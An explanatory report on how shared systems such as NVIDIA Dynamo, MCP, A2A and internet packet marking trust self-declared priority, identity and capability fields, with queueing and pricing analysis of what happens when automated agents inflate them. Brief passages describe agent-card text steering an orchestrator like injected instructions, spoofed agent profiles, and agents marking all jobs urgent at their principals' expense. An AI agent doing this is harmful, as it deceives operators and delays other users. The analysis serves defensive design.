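# Abuse of self-declared priority, identity and urgency fields by automated agents in shared systems

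## Fields that shared systems accept without checking

Systems that serve many users often rely on what those users state about themselves to decide whose work goes first and who does it. For example, an email's sender sets its importance flag, and the owner of a job on a university computing cluster estimates how long it will run. This works while the people who fill in such fields are honest, or while lying is more trouble than it is worth. It becomes less reliable when programs fill in the fields thousands of times a day for competing owners.

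Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for serving language models from a cluster of graphics processors, has fields of this sort. The sample request in NVIDIA's *Agent Hints* contains a model name, a line of input text and four optional hints that the calling program fills in. The first three set the priority to 5, the strict priority to 1 and the expected output length to 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The fourth makes Dynamo prepare for the next turn of the conversation before it arrives. Dynamo's frontend reads the hints and passes them to the components that act on them.

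| Hint | What the caller states | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | How important the request is; higher means more | The router, in ordering its queue; then, where supported, the engine that runs the model, in scheduling work and clearing its cache |
| Strict priority | A tier that goes ahead of every lower tier | The router only |
| Expected output length | How many tokens the reply will take | The router, in estimating how busy each worker is |
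| Speculative prefill | Whether to prepare the likely next turn | A background task that loads a worker's cache |

An operator has to switch priority on separately in each place, and it has no effect until requests have to wait. According to NVIDIA's *Prioritize Requests*, a router using a first-come, first-served policy then treats a higher-priority request as if it had arrived earlier. The router counts negative numbers as zero, so a client can move itself forward in that queue but not back. *Full-Stack Optimizations for Agentic Inference with Dynamo* (Dhanani and Kosec, 2026) reports that priority tags on latency-sensitive requests cut the median wait for the first token by up to 63% under moderate memory pressure.

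NVIDIA's *Priority Scheduling* has only one line on who may set a priority: the feature "lets a client mark one request as more important than another". It gives no maximum priority and no rule linking priority to the client's identity. The existing controls are in NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Guidelines*, which advises operators to put Dynamo behind a gateway that authenticates clients and limits their request rate. Operators can also make the frontend ignore most of NVIDIA's request extensions, including hints, which it honours by default. NVIDIA's stated reason for this option is that untrusted clients could steer requests to particular workers, with no mention of false priorities.

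The documentation describes the field and what acts on it, but it is not evidence that anyone has abused the field. The design makes sense because, as Dhanani and Kosec explain, an inference server sees only anonymous text, while the program that drives an agent knows which calls are quick lookups and which agents are stuck waiting. They write for teams that run open models on their own hardware. If one organisation owns both the caller and the server, inflating a priority harms only that organisation. But when two departments or two customers share the workers, each can gain by sending a bigger number.

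Dynamo's priority is a *self-declared field*, a piece of data on a request or profile whose value the party it describes can choose. A *trust boundary* is the point where data passes from a party the system does not control to one that acts on it. NVIDIA places Dynamo's trust boundary at the gateway and treats everything behind it as trusted network. A credential check at the gateway establishes who is calling but not whether the call is important, and the priority passes through with the rest of the request. A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and to whom the system charges its use. When a request jumps the queue, the principal benefits rather than the agent.

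### Five kinds of field

Self-declared fields cover priority, urgency, identity, size or need, and capability. Priority is a claim to a place in the order, like the red exclamation mark on an email. Urgency is a claim about time, as when a caller tells a clinic that a problem cannot wait until Monday. People confuse the two, but only urgency is a statement about the world, since the patient either needs the earlier appointment or does not. A priority of 5 is neither true nor false unless somebody has defined what a 5 is for, so without a definition, a client that always sends 5 is not lying.

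Dynamo and llm-d, two systems for routing model requests, both read identity from a request header. Dynamo accepts a tenant name there and uses it to keep customers' cached data separate. NVIDIA warns that this is not an authentication mechanism and that the gateway must authenticate any name it puts in the header. llm-d uses the identity in its header for fair sharing.

Dynamo's expected output length is a claim about the size of a reply in tokens, and a simple count can check it as soon as the reply ends. A claim about capability, like "fluent Spanish" on a CV, usually comes from a party that wants to get work, whereas the other claims usually come from a party that wants work done. If a capability claim is false, the damage falls on whoever assigned the work.

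Some fields do not fit neatly into one of these categories. NVIDIA also lets a Dynamo client use a header to name the family of queue it wants to join. This can be a claim about priority or about size, depending on how the operator has set up the queues.

### Four ways a field misleads

The simplest form of abuse is exaggeration by a sender that gives its true identity. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) points out that in open networks where agents hire one another, an agent with a verifiable identity may still inflate its abilities or invent a track record, so whoever picks agents cannot rely on self-description alone.

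Impersonation differs from exaggeration because the value might be sound if it came from the party it names. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) considers an attacker who takes over a legitimate company's web domain and replaces the profile of the company's agent. The attacker then benefits from any trust that others had placed in the company. A cryptographic signature helps against impersonation if the attacker has not also taken the signing key. It does nothing against exaggeration, because a sender who exaggerates signs with its own valid key.

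Instead of asking the sender to declare a value, designers may let the system infer it from behaviour that the sender controls. *Semantic Scheduling for LLM Inference* (2025) proposes a scheduler that judges urgency from the content of each request and lets critical requests, where delay might be fatal, bypass the rest. This design has no urgency field to falsify, but the sender writes the content and could make a request look more urgent than it is.

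Dynamo has a milder version. An optional component predicts how long each reply will be, from the length of the prompt and the earlier replies in the same session, and gives a higher priority to replies it expects to be short. This priority replaces the one the client sent, though the client can still influence it through its past conduct. The component does not replace the strict tier, which stays as the client set it.

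Finally, a priority value can be misread even when everyone involved is honest. In Dynamo, a higher number means a more important request. In vLLM, one of the engines Dynamo can drive, requests with lower numbers go first, so Dynamo converts between the two. If a programmer who knows vLLM also flips the sign before sending, the engine serves the most important requests last. Better authentication would not prevent this mistake. NVIDIA tells users to check for it when requests with lower numbers seem to be served first.

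### Who makes the false claim

A malicious claimant wants something beyond the resource itself, such as the data that comes with a task. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe one who registers a domain and publishes an agent profile solely to deceive. This is easy to do, since domains are cheap and the format is public. A self-interested claimant just wants its own job done sooner or its own service chosen. It may have broken no rule, particularly where none exists, as with Dynamo's priority. Other claimants are honestly mistaken or badly configured, such as the programmer with the flipped sign, or a team whose software sends top priority on every request because somebody set it that way during a test and forgot to change it back.

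A priority field can hold the same value whether it was set by an attacker, a self-interested claimant or a team that forgot about a setting. A defence that looks for signs of bad intent, such as hidden instructions in text, may catch the attacker but will miss the other two. Charging for high priority would restrain the self-interested claimant, but the team might not notice until the bill came, and an attacker using a stolen account would not care.

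### Agents, protocols and agent cards

An *AI agent* is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools or other agents to finish a task. A coding agent, for instance, reads files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again. An *orchestrator* is an agent that splits a task and chooses which other agents or tools handle each part.

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is an open protocol that agents use to find and call tools and data sources. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). When its maintainers released the current specification in July 2026, they reported that developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026).

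*Agent2Agent* (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents discover one another and delegate tasks, often across companies, whereas MCP connects an agent to tools. Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. A year after its release, more than 150 organisations supported it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Ghumare (2026) stresses in *A2A v1.0* that the design makes the remote agent opaque to the caller, which cannot see its model, memory or tools. The caller sees the agent's card before the task begins and the task's progress afterwards.

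The *agent card* is the machine-readable file in which an agent states its name, skills and address under A2A. It is usually published at a fixed path on the agent's web domain. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues count fourteen fields in version 1.0, eight of them compulsory. Several fields, including the description and the list of skills, hold free text. Signatures are optional.

A card makes two kinds of capability claim. Some are technical flags that the protocol ties to behaviour. For example, an agent whose card does not offer push notifications must return a specified error when asked for them. The others are skills, described in prose, which a routing agent reads when deciding where to send work. Ghumare tells developers that the sample requests under each skill are closer to product copy than to documentation. This advice is reasonable for honest developers, but it shows how little difference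 there is between describing an agent and promoting it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that the A2A specification gives no binding guidance on judging whether a card deserves trust, beyond checking that its format is valid.

MCP also has self-declared fields. The server that provides a tool can label it read-only, and the client, the agent's software, may then skip asking the user for permission. In March 2026 the maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that a server can make this claim "and delete your files anyway". The specification therefore calls such labels hints and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it cannot trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore labels from untrusted servers.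 The compromise left each client to decide how much weight to give the labels. The maintainers report that most clients treat any installed server as trusted.

The maintainers also offer a test for new labels. A label is a hint if it informs a decision and stays useful even when some servers get it wrong. If a label is useful only when it is true, its proposer is asking for a contract, and something other than the label has to enforce it. Dynamo's priority field qualifies as a hint when one organisation fills it in, but not when rival principals share the queue.

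### What automation changes

People have always marked their own letters urgent, and network engineers have dealt with priority marks on data packets for decades. Agents can make these claims far more often. Dhanani and Kosec put a single coding-agent session at hundreds of calls to the model, and the lead agent may start several helpers that make their own calls. Each call is another chance to state a priority. Protocol changes are also giving clients more chances to describe themselves. The July 2026 revision of MCP dropped the opening handshake between client and server, and, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the client now states its version and capabilities in every request.

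Agents can also vary their claims with almost no effort. Someone who phones the clinic with a new emergency each week soon gets a reputation, and most people would be embarrassed well before that. A program can send different values on successive requests and keep whichever gets the faster answer, and if nobody keeps records by principal, no reputation forms. Automation also helps the server, which can compare the expected output length with the actual one on every request, as no receptionist could. But somebody has to build that check, and it works only for claims that a later fact can contradict.

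The reader has also changed from a person to a program. When an orchestrator looks for help, it fetches the card, reads it and decides whether to call the agent, "all without human review", in the words of Guirao Aguilera and colleagues. They place the trust boundary at the moment the card's text enters the orchestrator's working context, before the other agent has done anything. From then on, the text can influence the orchestrator's choice as an instruction as well as a description, and researchers have already found several ways to exploit this in A2A. A human reviewer might question why a weather service offers to move cryptocurrency. But MCP's maintainers observe that people who build autonomous agents regard confirmation prompts as friction and rely instead on sandboxing, which limits what a program can reach.

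## What queueing theory and mechanism design predict when priority is free to claim

A small queue shows what happens when anyone can freely claim priority. Suppose a server handles one job at a time and takes an average of 1 second per job. Urgent jobs arrive at random at a rate of 0.2 per second, and ordinary jobs at 0.6 per second. The server takes urgent jobs before ordinary ones but never interrupts a job it has started. It identifies urgent jobs only by their labels, which the senders choose.

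### One server and two kinds of job

Job lengths also vary at random, and a job in progress has another second to go on average, however long it has already run. (Queueing theorists call this an exponential distribution, and the whole arrangement an M/M/1 queue.) The server is busy 80% of the time, so a new arrival waits an average of R = 0.8 seconds for the job in progress to finish. Urgent jobs take up a share ρ₁ = 0.2 of the server's time, and ordinary jobs take up ρ₂ = 0.6. Their average waits before service begins are W₁ and W₂.

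An urgent job waits for the job in progress and for any urgent jobs already in line, which amount to ρ₁W₁ seconds of work on average. So W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁, which gives

W₁ = R / (1 − ρ₁) = 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 second.

An ordinary job waits for everything already in line, and then for any urgent jobs that turn up and overtake it. So W₂ = R + ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + ρ₁W₂, which gives

W₂ = R / [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂)] = 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.2) = 5 seconds.

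If every sender claims urgency, the server cannot use the labels to rank jobs and handles them all in a single line. The average wait is then R / (1 − 0.8) = 4 seconds. It is also 4 seconds when the labels are honest, because a quarter of the jobs wait 1 second and the rest wait 5. False labels therefore do not slow the server down, but they make urgent jobs wait longer and the others wait less.

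The harm from false labels depends on how much the cost of delay differs between jobs. Suppose a second of delay costs the owner of an urgent job 10 cents and the owner of an ordinary job 1 cent. With honest labels, the total cost of delay is (0.2 × 1 × 10) + (0.6 × 5 × 1) = 5 cents for every second the system runs. When everyone claims urgency, it rises to (0.2 × 4 × 10) + (0.6 × 4 × 1) = 10.4 cents. If a second of delay cost every owner the same, the two totals would be equal and false labels would do no overall harm.

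The owner of each ordinary job still gains by labelling it urgent. If all other jobs are labelled correctly, the false label cuts the job's wait from 5 seconds to 1 and saves the owner 4 cents. The saving grows as false labels spread, because both waits lengthen while the wait for jobs labelled ordinary remains five times the wait for those labelled urgent.

| Ordinary jobs that claim urgency | Wait with an urgent label | Wait with an ordinary label | What an ordinary job saves by lying | Total cost of delay per second |
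|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 s | 5 s | 4 cents | 5 cents |
| Half | 1.6 s | 8 s | 6.4 cents | 6.08 cents |
| All | 4 s | 20 s | 16 cents | 10.4 cents |

The 20 seconds in the last row is how long the last honestly labelled ordinary job would wait. That gives a sender who began by labelling truthfully a strong reason to stop. Appealing to the ordinary senders' common interest would not help either, because when they all lie, each of their jobs waits a second less, while each urgent job waits 3 seconds longer. Only a principal that owns both kinds of job, and so bears the whole 10.4 cents, has a reason to keep the labels honest. Dynamo's priority field works well inside a single organisation for the same reason.

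### Charging for the delay a job causes

Economists' usual remedy is to make each sender pay for the delay it causes others. Dolan (1978) proved that if the price of priority equals the cost of that delay, a user does best by reporting its own delay cost truthfully. Mendelson and Whang (1990), in *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Priority Pricing for the M/M/1 Queue*, worked out the prices for a queue with several classes of user, each with its own delay cost, average job length and demand. Under these prices, when users choose how many jobs to send and what priority to claim, their choices produce the highest total net value.

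In the example, the server works at the same speed whatever the labels, so when a job switches from ordinary to urgent and saves 4 seconds, the other jobs lose 4 seconds between them. Differentiating the waiting formulas shows that 0.25 seconds of this falls on other urgent jobs, at 10 cents a second, and 3.75 seconds on ordinary jobs, at 1 cent a second. The surcharge for urgency equals the total cost of that delay, which is 2.5 + 3.75 = 6.25 cents. Switching saves an ordinary job only 4 cents' worth of delay, so its owner does better to label it honestly. It saves an urgent job 40 cents' worth, so its owner still gains by paying the surcharge.

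Mendelson and Whang's full prices are higher, because every job lengthens the queue, whatever its label. In the example, they are 21.25 cents for an ordinary job and 27.5 cents for an urgent one. The surcharge alone is enough to get owners to label their jobs truthfully when the number of jobs is fixed. The full prices also discourage jobs that are worth less to their owners than the delay they cause.

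Surcharges on urgent jobs bring in 0.2 × 6.25 = 1.25 cents per second, which the operator could refund. Split equally among all jobs, whatever their labels, the refund would be about 1.56 cents per job. An ordinary job loses 1 cent's worth of time when the queue goes from no working labels to honest ones, so the refund more than covers its loss. Because the refund does not depend on the label, it gives no one a reason to lie, though a large one might tempt people to send jobs they do not need.

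A rule is *incentive-compatible* if telling the truth is each participant's best choice under it. *Priority Pricing in Queues with a Continuous Distribution of Customer Valuations* (Doroudi, Akan and colleagues, 2013) defines this formally. Let u(v, x) be the net benefit, after subtracting the price and the cost of waiting, to a customer of true type v who reports x. The condition is that u(v, x) ≤ max{u(v, v), 0} for every v and x, which means that no lie does better than both telling the truth and staying away. The full prices in the example satisfy it. Including price and delay, an ordinary job costs its owner 26.25 cents if labelled ordinary and 28.5 cents if labelled urgent. An urgent job costs 37.5 cents if labelled urgent and 71.25 cents if labelled ordinary.

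This definition assumes that everyone else is telling the truth. In the example, the 6.25-cent surcharge deters false urgency claims only until more than 48% of ordinary jobs are labelled urgent. Beyond that point, a false label saves more than the surcharge. If all ordinary jobs are already labelled urgent, a false label saves 16 cents, so the surcharge deters no one. An operator could therefore introduce the correct price and see no change in a queue where agents have long sent top priority by default.

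The operator could solve this by recalculating the surcharge from the labels it receives. If half the ordinary jobs were falsely labelled urgent, the formula would give 20.8 cents, well above the 6.4 cents that each false label saves. Or the operator could set a fixed surcharge of between 16 and 32 cents, which in this queue makes honest labelling the better choice for both kinds of job, however other jobs are labelled. The fixed surcharge overcharges urgent jobs for the delay they cause, and some may not be submitted as a result.

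Both fixes require the operator to know the two delay costs and the arrival rates. It does not need to know which job is which, but it needs reliable figures for the whole population, and the operator of a new agent platform is unlikely to have them. The operator's aims also matter. Doroudi and colleagues look for the prices that bring in the most revenue, and they describe earlier work in which a profit-maximising server deliberately idles so that customers will pay to avoid the wait. They also found that, in a variety of settings, selling five priority levels captured over 99% of the revenue available from an unlimited number.

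### An auction for a language model's queue

An operator that does not know participants' delay costs can ask for bids. The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* rule picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the loss that its bid causes the others. In *Inference Auctions*, Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to requests waiting for a language model. They say that most major model providers now sell priority in two or three fixed-price tiers, which give users little room to show how much they care about delay.

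In their auction, the bidder states how much moving a request from the back of the current batch to the front would be worth. Moving halfway is worth half as much. If three unrelated requests have honest bids of 8, 5 and 2 cents, the server handles them in that order. Had the first bid been zero, the other two requests would each have moved up a place, gaining 2.5 cents and 1 cent, so the first bidder pays 3.5 cents. The second pays 1 cent for keeping the third request out of the middle place. The third pays nothing because its request doesn't delay the others.

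If the owner of the second request bids 9 cents to get to the front, the 8-cent request drops to the middle and loses 4 cents of value. The 2-cent request still misses the middle place, which would have been worth 1 cent to it. The overbidding owner is therefore charged 5 cents, exactly what first place is worth to them, and gains nothing. An honest bid would have left them 1.5 cents ahead after payment. The same logic holds for any set of bids, because a participant's bid can change its place, but the charge for that place depends only on what the others bid. Honest bidding is therefore the best choice even when the others lie, which the 6.25-cent surcharge could not guarantee.

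Language-model servers keep the processed opening of a prompt in a cache and reuse it for later prompts that begin the same way. A server that switches between unrelated prompts pushes these openings out of the cache and has to process them again. Harris and colleagues therefore arrange the waiting requests in a tree, with prompts that share an opening on the same branch. The server finishes one branch before it starts the next, and bids decide only the order of the branches at each fork.

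The branch with the highest average bid goes first. The average is the right measure because a branch of ten requests delays the next branch by ten places, so its total bid has to be judged against its size. This can look unfair to an individual. In one of the paper's illustrations, a request with an $8 bid goes after one with a $3 bid because the other bids in its branch are too low.

Harris and colleagues proved that the best order the constraint permits always achieves at least half of the best possible total value. Any permitted order is also permitted in reverse, and a request served late in one is served early in the other, so the better of the two always reaches at least half. The loss was smaller in their experiments, which queued 1,024 requests for a 32-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. When the values of different requests were independent of each other, their auction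 produced 12% to 18.6% more total value than a server that groups requests by branch but ignores bids.

The gain reached 100% in a test with correlated values, where one group of related requests had positive bids and all other requests bid zero. A server that ignores bids puts such a group halfway down the line on average, so moving it to the front can roughly double the value. The authors think this case may be the most realistic, and it is plausible for agent traffic, where one principal's helpers all begin with the same long instructions. The gain was smaller in small batches, and in one test with 32 requests at a time it was only 1%.

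By the paper's measure, the auction achieved about 80% of the value produced by ordering on bids alone. But ordering on bids alone ruined cache reuse, making the average wait for the first token 2.4 times as long on recorded coding-agent sessions and 12 times as long on prompts that branched from long articles. The paper measures value by places in line rather than seconds, so an order with much longer waits can still score higher. If delay costs were in cents per second, as in the two-class example, a twelvefold wait would outweigh any benefit from better sorting. Grouping saved time except when all the prompts fit in the cache, and in that case it reduced value by 20%.

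These experiments show that the auction sorts requests well and adds little overhead. They do not test whether users would bid honestly, because Harris and colleagues generated the values themselves and made every simulated user bid truthfully. The argument that users would bid honestly rests on the proof, which covers bids and treats the prompts and the make-up of each batch as fixed.

### Sharing without money

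Many shared systems cannot charge their users, such as university clusters and the internal platforms of companies whose departments do not bill one another. If users share one resource, such as processor time, an equal split works well. Anyone who needs less than an equal share gets what they need, and the others divide the remainder. Users gain nothing by overstating their needs, because nobody can take more than an equal share while others are still short.

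Splitting resources equally is harder when jobs need several of them in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extends the equal split to this case. A user's dominant resource is the one it holds the largest fraction of, and that fraction is its dominant share. Whenever there is room for another task, the scheduler launches one for the user with the smallest dominant share.

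In an example from Ghodsi and colleagues' conference slides, two users, here called Ann and Ben, share a cluster with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of Ann's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 11% of the processors and 22% of the memory, so memory is her dominant resource. Each of Ben's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so his dominant resource is processors, at 33% per task. Suppose Ben's first task starts, followed by Ann's. Ann has the smaller dominant share, 22% to Ben's 33%, so she gets the next task and rises to 44%. Ben now has the smaller share, so he gets the next task and rises to 67%. Ann's third task then brings her to 67% too, and all 9 processors are in use. Ann is running three tasks and Ben two, and each holds two-thirds of their dominant resource.

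Suppose Ben overstates his need for processors and claims 4 per task. The scheduler still gives him two-thirds of the processors, but it now counts these 6 processors as enough for only one and a half tasks and allocates memory to match, so he gets less done than before. (The arithmetic treats tasks as divisible, as the theory does.) If he instead overstates his need for memory and claims 2 GB per task, his dominant share does not change and he still runs two tasks, with some memory sitting idle.

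The second lie would have helped Ben under a rule that economists might have suggested first, which gives both users an equal claim on every resource and lets them trade in a competitive market. With honest claims, Ben gets 55% of the processors. When he claims 2 GB per task, he gets 60%, and Ann's share of the memory falls from 91% to 80%. A scheduler that tries to keep the whole cluster busy is also easy to mislead. Ghodsi and colleagues describe two users with identical tasks that need more memory than processors. If one user claims to need equal amounts of both, that user's tasks appear to fill the machines better, so the scheduler favours them.

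The same slides report two cases of users gaming earlier rules. A cloud provider's system split work into two stages, map and reduce, and set a separate quota for each. Some users found that the map quota was low, so they wrote their map work to run in the slots meant for reduce. A search company offered dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough, for example 80% of the time. Users ran useless loops to make the machines look busier.

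These are brief anecdotes about unnamed companies, without numbers or dates. *Multi-tenancy in Datacenters* (Stoica and Ghodsi, 2018) repeats them and adds little. Still, they show that a company's own engineers will learn a scheduler's rule and write code to suit it. The busy loops are the more instructive case because those users made no false statement. Their machines really were running at 80%, and a more accurate meter would have confirmed it. Replacing a self-declared field with a measurement does not help much if users can easily produce whatever the system measures.

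Stoica and Ghodsi call dominant resource fairness the de facto scheduler in Hadoop and Mesos, two widely used cluster systems, and say one Mesos cluster at Twitter had around 10,000 machines. They also report that other researchers later proved it to be the only policy that rewards honesty, leaves nobody worse off than with an equal slice of the cluster, and wastes nothing that someone could use. But some Hadoop versions that combined it with a hierarchy of departments and teams left resources idle or starved some users, so the designers had to produce a new variant.

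*Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, by Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, explains that the honesty result assumes users need their resources in fixed proportions. A job that can run with less memory if it gets more processor time does not fit. More important for queues, the rule does not account for urgency. It would treat the 10-cent and 1-cent jobs in the earlier example equally and lose the benefit of telling them apart. An operator can give important users more weight, but if users choose their own weights, priority is again free to claim.

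### Budgets, collusion and multiple accounts

The proofs behind these rules assume that each participant decides for itself, has enough money to act on its preferences and cares about what it spends. Each of these assumptions is less likely to hold for automated agents.

Budgets are the mildest problem. An honest bid is best in any single batch, but an agent that bids honestly in every batch may run out of money partway through the day. Harris and colleagues designed an automatic bidder that scales all its owner's values down by a common factor, lowering the factor after overspending and raising it after underspending. In a simulation over 60 batches, total value fell by about 10% on average compared with a single auction. The loss occurs when some bidders have to scale down more than others, which can change the order of the bids. If everyone scales by the same factor, the order stays the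 same, as when bids of 8, 5 and 2 are all halved.

After that, the operator can no longer infer urgency from a bid. A low bidder may have a trivial request, or a pressing one and little money left. The fixed surcharge has the same flaw. A principal with 5 cents left cannot pay 6.25 cents to have its urgent job served early, even though the delay will cost it 40 cents.

Collusion is harder to deal with, and Harris and colleagues leave it as an open problem. In their auction, each participant's charge depends on the bids of those behind it in the queue, so bidders who coordinate can lower one another's bills. If the owners of the 8-, 5- and 2-cent requests agreed to bid a tenth of their true values, the server would handle the requests in the same order but collect 0.45 cents instead of 4.5. The operator would lose revenue, but no one would wait longer. The damage is greater when the coalition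 includes only some of the users, because its members may also coordinate to get ahead of outsiders. Researchers have begun to study this in experiments on coalitions of agents in a GPU queue.

A very large customer raises similar problems without colluding with anyone. Van Mieghem (2000) showed in *Price and Service Discrimination in Queuing Systems* that his pricing scheme is incentive-compatible when customers are many, small and independent and their jobs take similar times. In his model, one big corporate customer is equivalent to many small ones in collusion. In the two-class queue, 2.5 cents of the 6.25-cent surcharge pays for delay to other urgent jobs. A single principal that owns all the urgent jobs already bears that delay, so the surcharge makes it pay twice. It will still label its jobs honestly, because urgency is worth 40 cents to each of them, but it may send fewer jobs than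 it should.

The reverse case is a principal that poses as many users. A flat charge per job is immune to this, since ten jobs cost the same from one account or ten. Dominant resource fairness is vulnerable because it divides the cluster by user. If Ann could register twice in the example above, her tasks would rise from 3 to about 4.2 and Ben's would fall from 2 to about 1.4, even if she reported every task's needs truthfully. The inference auction also depends on identity, because it calculates a user's charge by setting all of that user's bids to zero together, which requires identifying all the requests that belong to the same owner. A rule that makes people honest about their needs can therefore still depend on another self-declared field, the name on the account. A program can open extra accounts with less effort than a person, as often as the operator allows.

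### Agents that spend someone else's money

All the pricing results assume that whoever claims priority also bears the cost. Harris and colleagues state the standard assumption that a user's net benefit is the value of its place in line minus what it pays. This may not hold for an AI agent. If its developers judged it on finishing tasks quickly, and its principal sees the bill only at the end of the month, the surcharge has no effect on what the agent does. People on expense accounts also have less reason to economize, but they usually know that someone will question expensive purchases.

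Suppose every agent in the two-class queue ignores the surcharge and marks every job urgent. Each job waits 4 seconds, and delay costs the principals 10.4 cents a second, just as when priority was free. The principals also pay 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 cents a second in surcharges. A principal that noticed could tell its agent to label ordinary jobs honestly, but each of those jobs would then wait 20 seconds instead of 4. It would save 6.25 cents per ordinary job but lose 16 cents' worth of time, so it would do better to let the agent keep marking them urgent.

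The automatic bidder avoids this problem because its designers made it count every payment as a loss to its owner. General-purpose agents do not do this unless someone designs them to. A limit on something scarcer than the principal's money, such as a quota of urgent claims, might work better, because an agent that uses a claim on a trivial job will not have it for the next urgent one.

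## Network packet markings: standards and measurements

Every packet on the internet has a six-bit header field where the sender can request a type of treatment. Its 64 possible values are called *Differentiated Services codepoints* (DSCPs). The default, 0, means ordinary service. The usual value for voice calls is 46, and 1 is for traffic that can wait until all other traffic has been sent. Before 1998, the first three bits were a separate precedence field with values from 0 to 7, and some routers still treat them that way.

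### Checks at the edge of the network

*An Architecture for Differentiated Services* (Blake, Black and colleagues, 1998) assigns the difficult work to routers at the edge of each network. An edge router identifies the sender, measures how much it has been sending, and sets or corrects the codepoint. Routers further in look up the codepoint in a table to decide how to treat the packet, for instance by putting it in a faster queue. Engineers call this treatment a per-hop behaviour, because each router applies it separately. Inner routers store no records of individual customers, so they stay simple enough for very large networks. They also need not check that a codepoint is legitimate before acting on it. The document is an informational memo from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, and later standards build on it.

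Senders can still mark their own packets. Blake and colleagues give the example of a company that wants its chief executive's packets to go first. Either the executive's computer or the first router can mark them. Marking them on the computer has an advantage because its software can identify which packets matter. Dynamo accepts priority hints from agent software for the same reason.

Blake and colleagues call it theft of service when a sender marks packets for a service it has no right to use. If this traffic uses up the capacity, the theft becomes a denial of service to everyone else. In their design, the main defence is the router where traffic enters a network, which must discard packets with unacceptable codepoints or change the codepoints to acceptable ones. *Re-marking* means overwriting a priority label at a trust boundary with a value the receiving system chooses. If two networks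 have no agreement about better service, the router may reset every codepoint to 0.

Two networks can also agree that the sending side will mark its traffic correctly. The receiving router must still be ready for traffic that breaks the agreement, and should log the time, addresses and codepoint of any it finds. Some codepoints may require proof that the sender is entitled to them. The proof can be cryptographic, or the operator may know that a cable leads to one customer's building.

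A computer inside the network counts as the entry point for its own traffic and has to mark that traffic properly. This is reasonable when the operator runs the machine, but if the machine is a rented server running a customer's agents, the trust boundary has to move to the first router the operator controls.

### How a token bucket limits claims

*Policing* means measuring traffic or requests against an agreed limit and dropping or downgrading the excess. The usual meter is a token bucket, which fills at a set rate up to a maximum size. Suppose a customer's bucket gains 100,000 tokens a second and holds at most 20,000, and each token lets one byte through with priority. If the bucket is full after a quiet spell and the customer sends 50 packets of 1,000 bytes at once, the first 20 get priority and the other 30 exceed the limit. A tenth of a second later, the bucket has gained 10,000 tokens,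 enough for ten more packets. In any period of t seconds, at most 20,000 + 100,000t bytes get priority.

The operator can hold the excess traffic until tokens arrive, discard it, re-mark it to a lower class, or let it through unchanged and record it, perhaps for billing.

A token bucket gives customers a reason to label only their urgent packets, even though it doesn't check whether a packet is urgent. Suppose a customer sends a steady 400 packets a second, of which 100 are urgent, and has enough tokens for 100 packets a second. If the customer labels only the urgent packets, they all get priority. If the customer labels everything, about three-quarters of the urgent packets lose priority. The operator doesn't need to charge anyone or know how much delay harms the customer.

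*Can We Trust Server DSCP Marking?*, a 2020 post on the ipSpace.net networking blog, says that server markings can't be trusted, but still advises operators to let customers mark their own traffic and to police the total against a service agreement. It also suggests having a graph ready to show customers who complain that their high-priority traffic is disappearing.

A reader's comment under the post points out that limits on individual senders do not protect a link they share further along. If 10,000 servers may each send 100 megabits a second of high-priority traffic, together they may send 1,000 gigabits a second, but the company's link to the outside might carry only 1 gigabit a second. The same thing could happen with AI agents if an orchestrator starts hundreds of helpers and each gets its own bucket, but a limit on the principal would prevent it.

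### What networks do to markings

Applications now set codepoints without agreement with a network operator. The main example is WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls. Barik, Welzl and colleagues (2019), in *On the utility of unregulated IP DiffServ Code Point (DSCP) usage*, measured whether such marking affects delay. They compared unmarked probes with probes carrying one of three WebRTC codepoints. Barik and colleagues' slides for *FloodBox* (2019) list these codepoints as telephony, multimedia conferencing and low-priority data.

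Barik and colleagues measured more than 100,000 links. On about 3% of them, routers consistently delayed marked probes less than unmarked ones when the link was congested. On about 2%, routers delayed marked probes more, by a comparable amount, whichever of the three codepoints they carried. A sender that marked ordinary traffic as urgent would therefore gain on very few links and lose on nearly as many. Networks often changed the codepoint or set it to zero, although it sometimes survived across several networks. Serious harm from using a codepoint was extremely rare.

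Mobile networks change markings much more. Custura, Venne and Fairhurst (2017), in *Exploring DSCP modification pathologies in mobile edge networks*, tested 12 mobile operators in Italy, Spain, Sweden and Norway. They sent packets from 107 connection points to 86 web addresses, a total of 9,202 pairs. Each packet has a counter that every router lowers by one, and the router where it reaches zero returns an error message quoting the packet's header. They started the counter at 1, then 2, then 3, so that they could read the codepoint at one router after another.

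At the first router, between 54% and 85% of packets had a new codepoint, depending on their original one. This included 71% of packets sent with codepoint 0, which requests no special treatment, so the operators appear to have applied their own labels to all traffic, not just to packets whose senders claimed too much priority. When packets marked for voice left the operator's network, 36% still had their original codepoint and 48% had been reduced to 0. Only 3 of 60 routers inside the mobile networks (5%) left codepoints unchanged, compared with 83% of the roughly 700 routers on the full paths.

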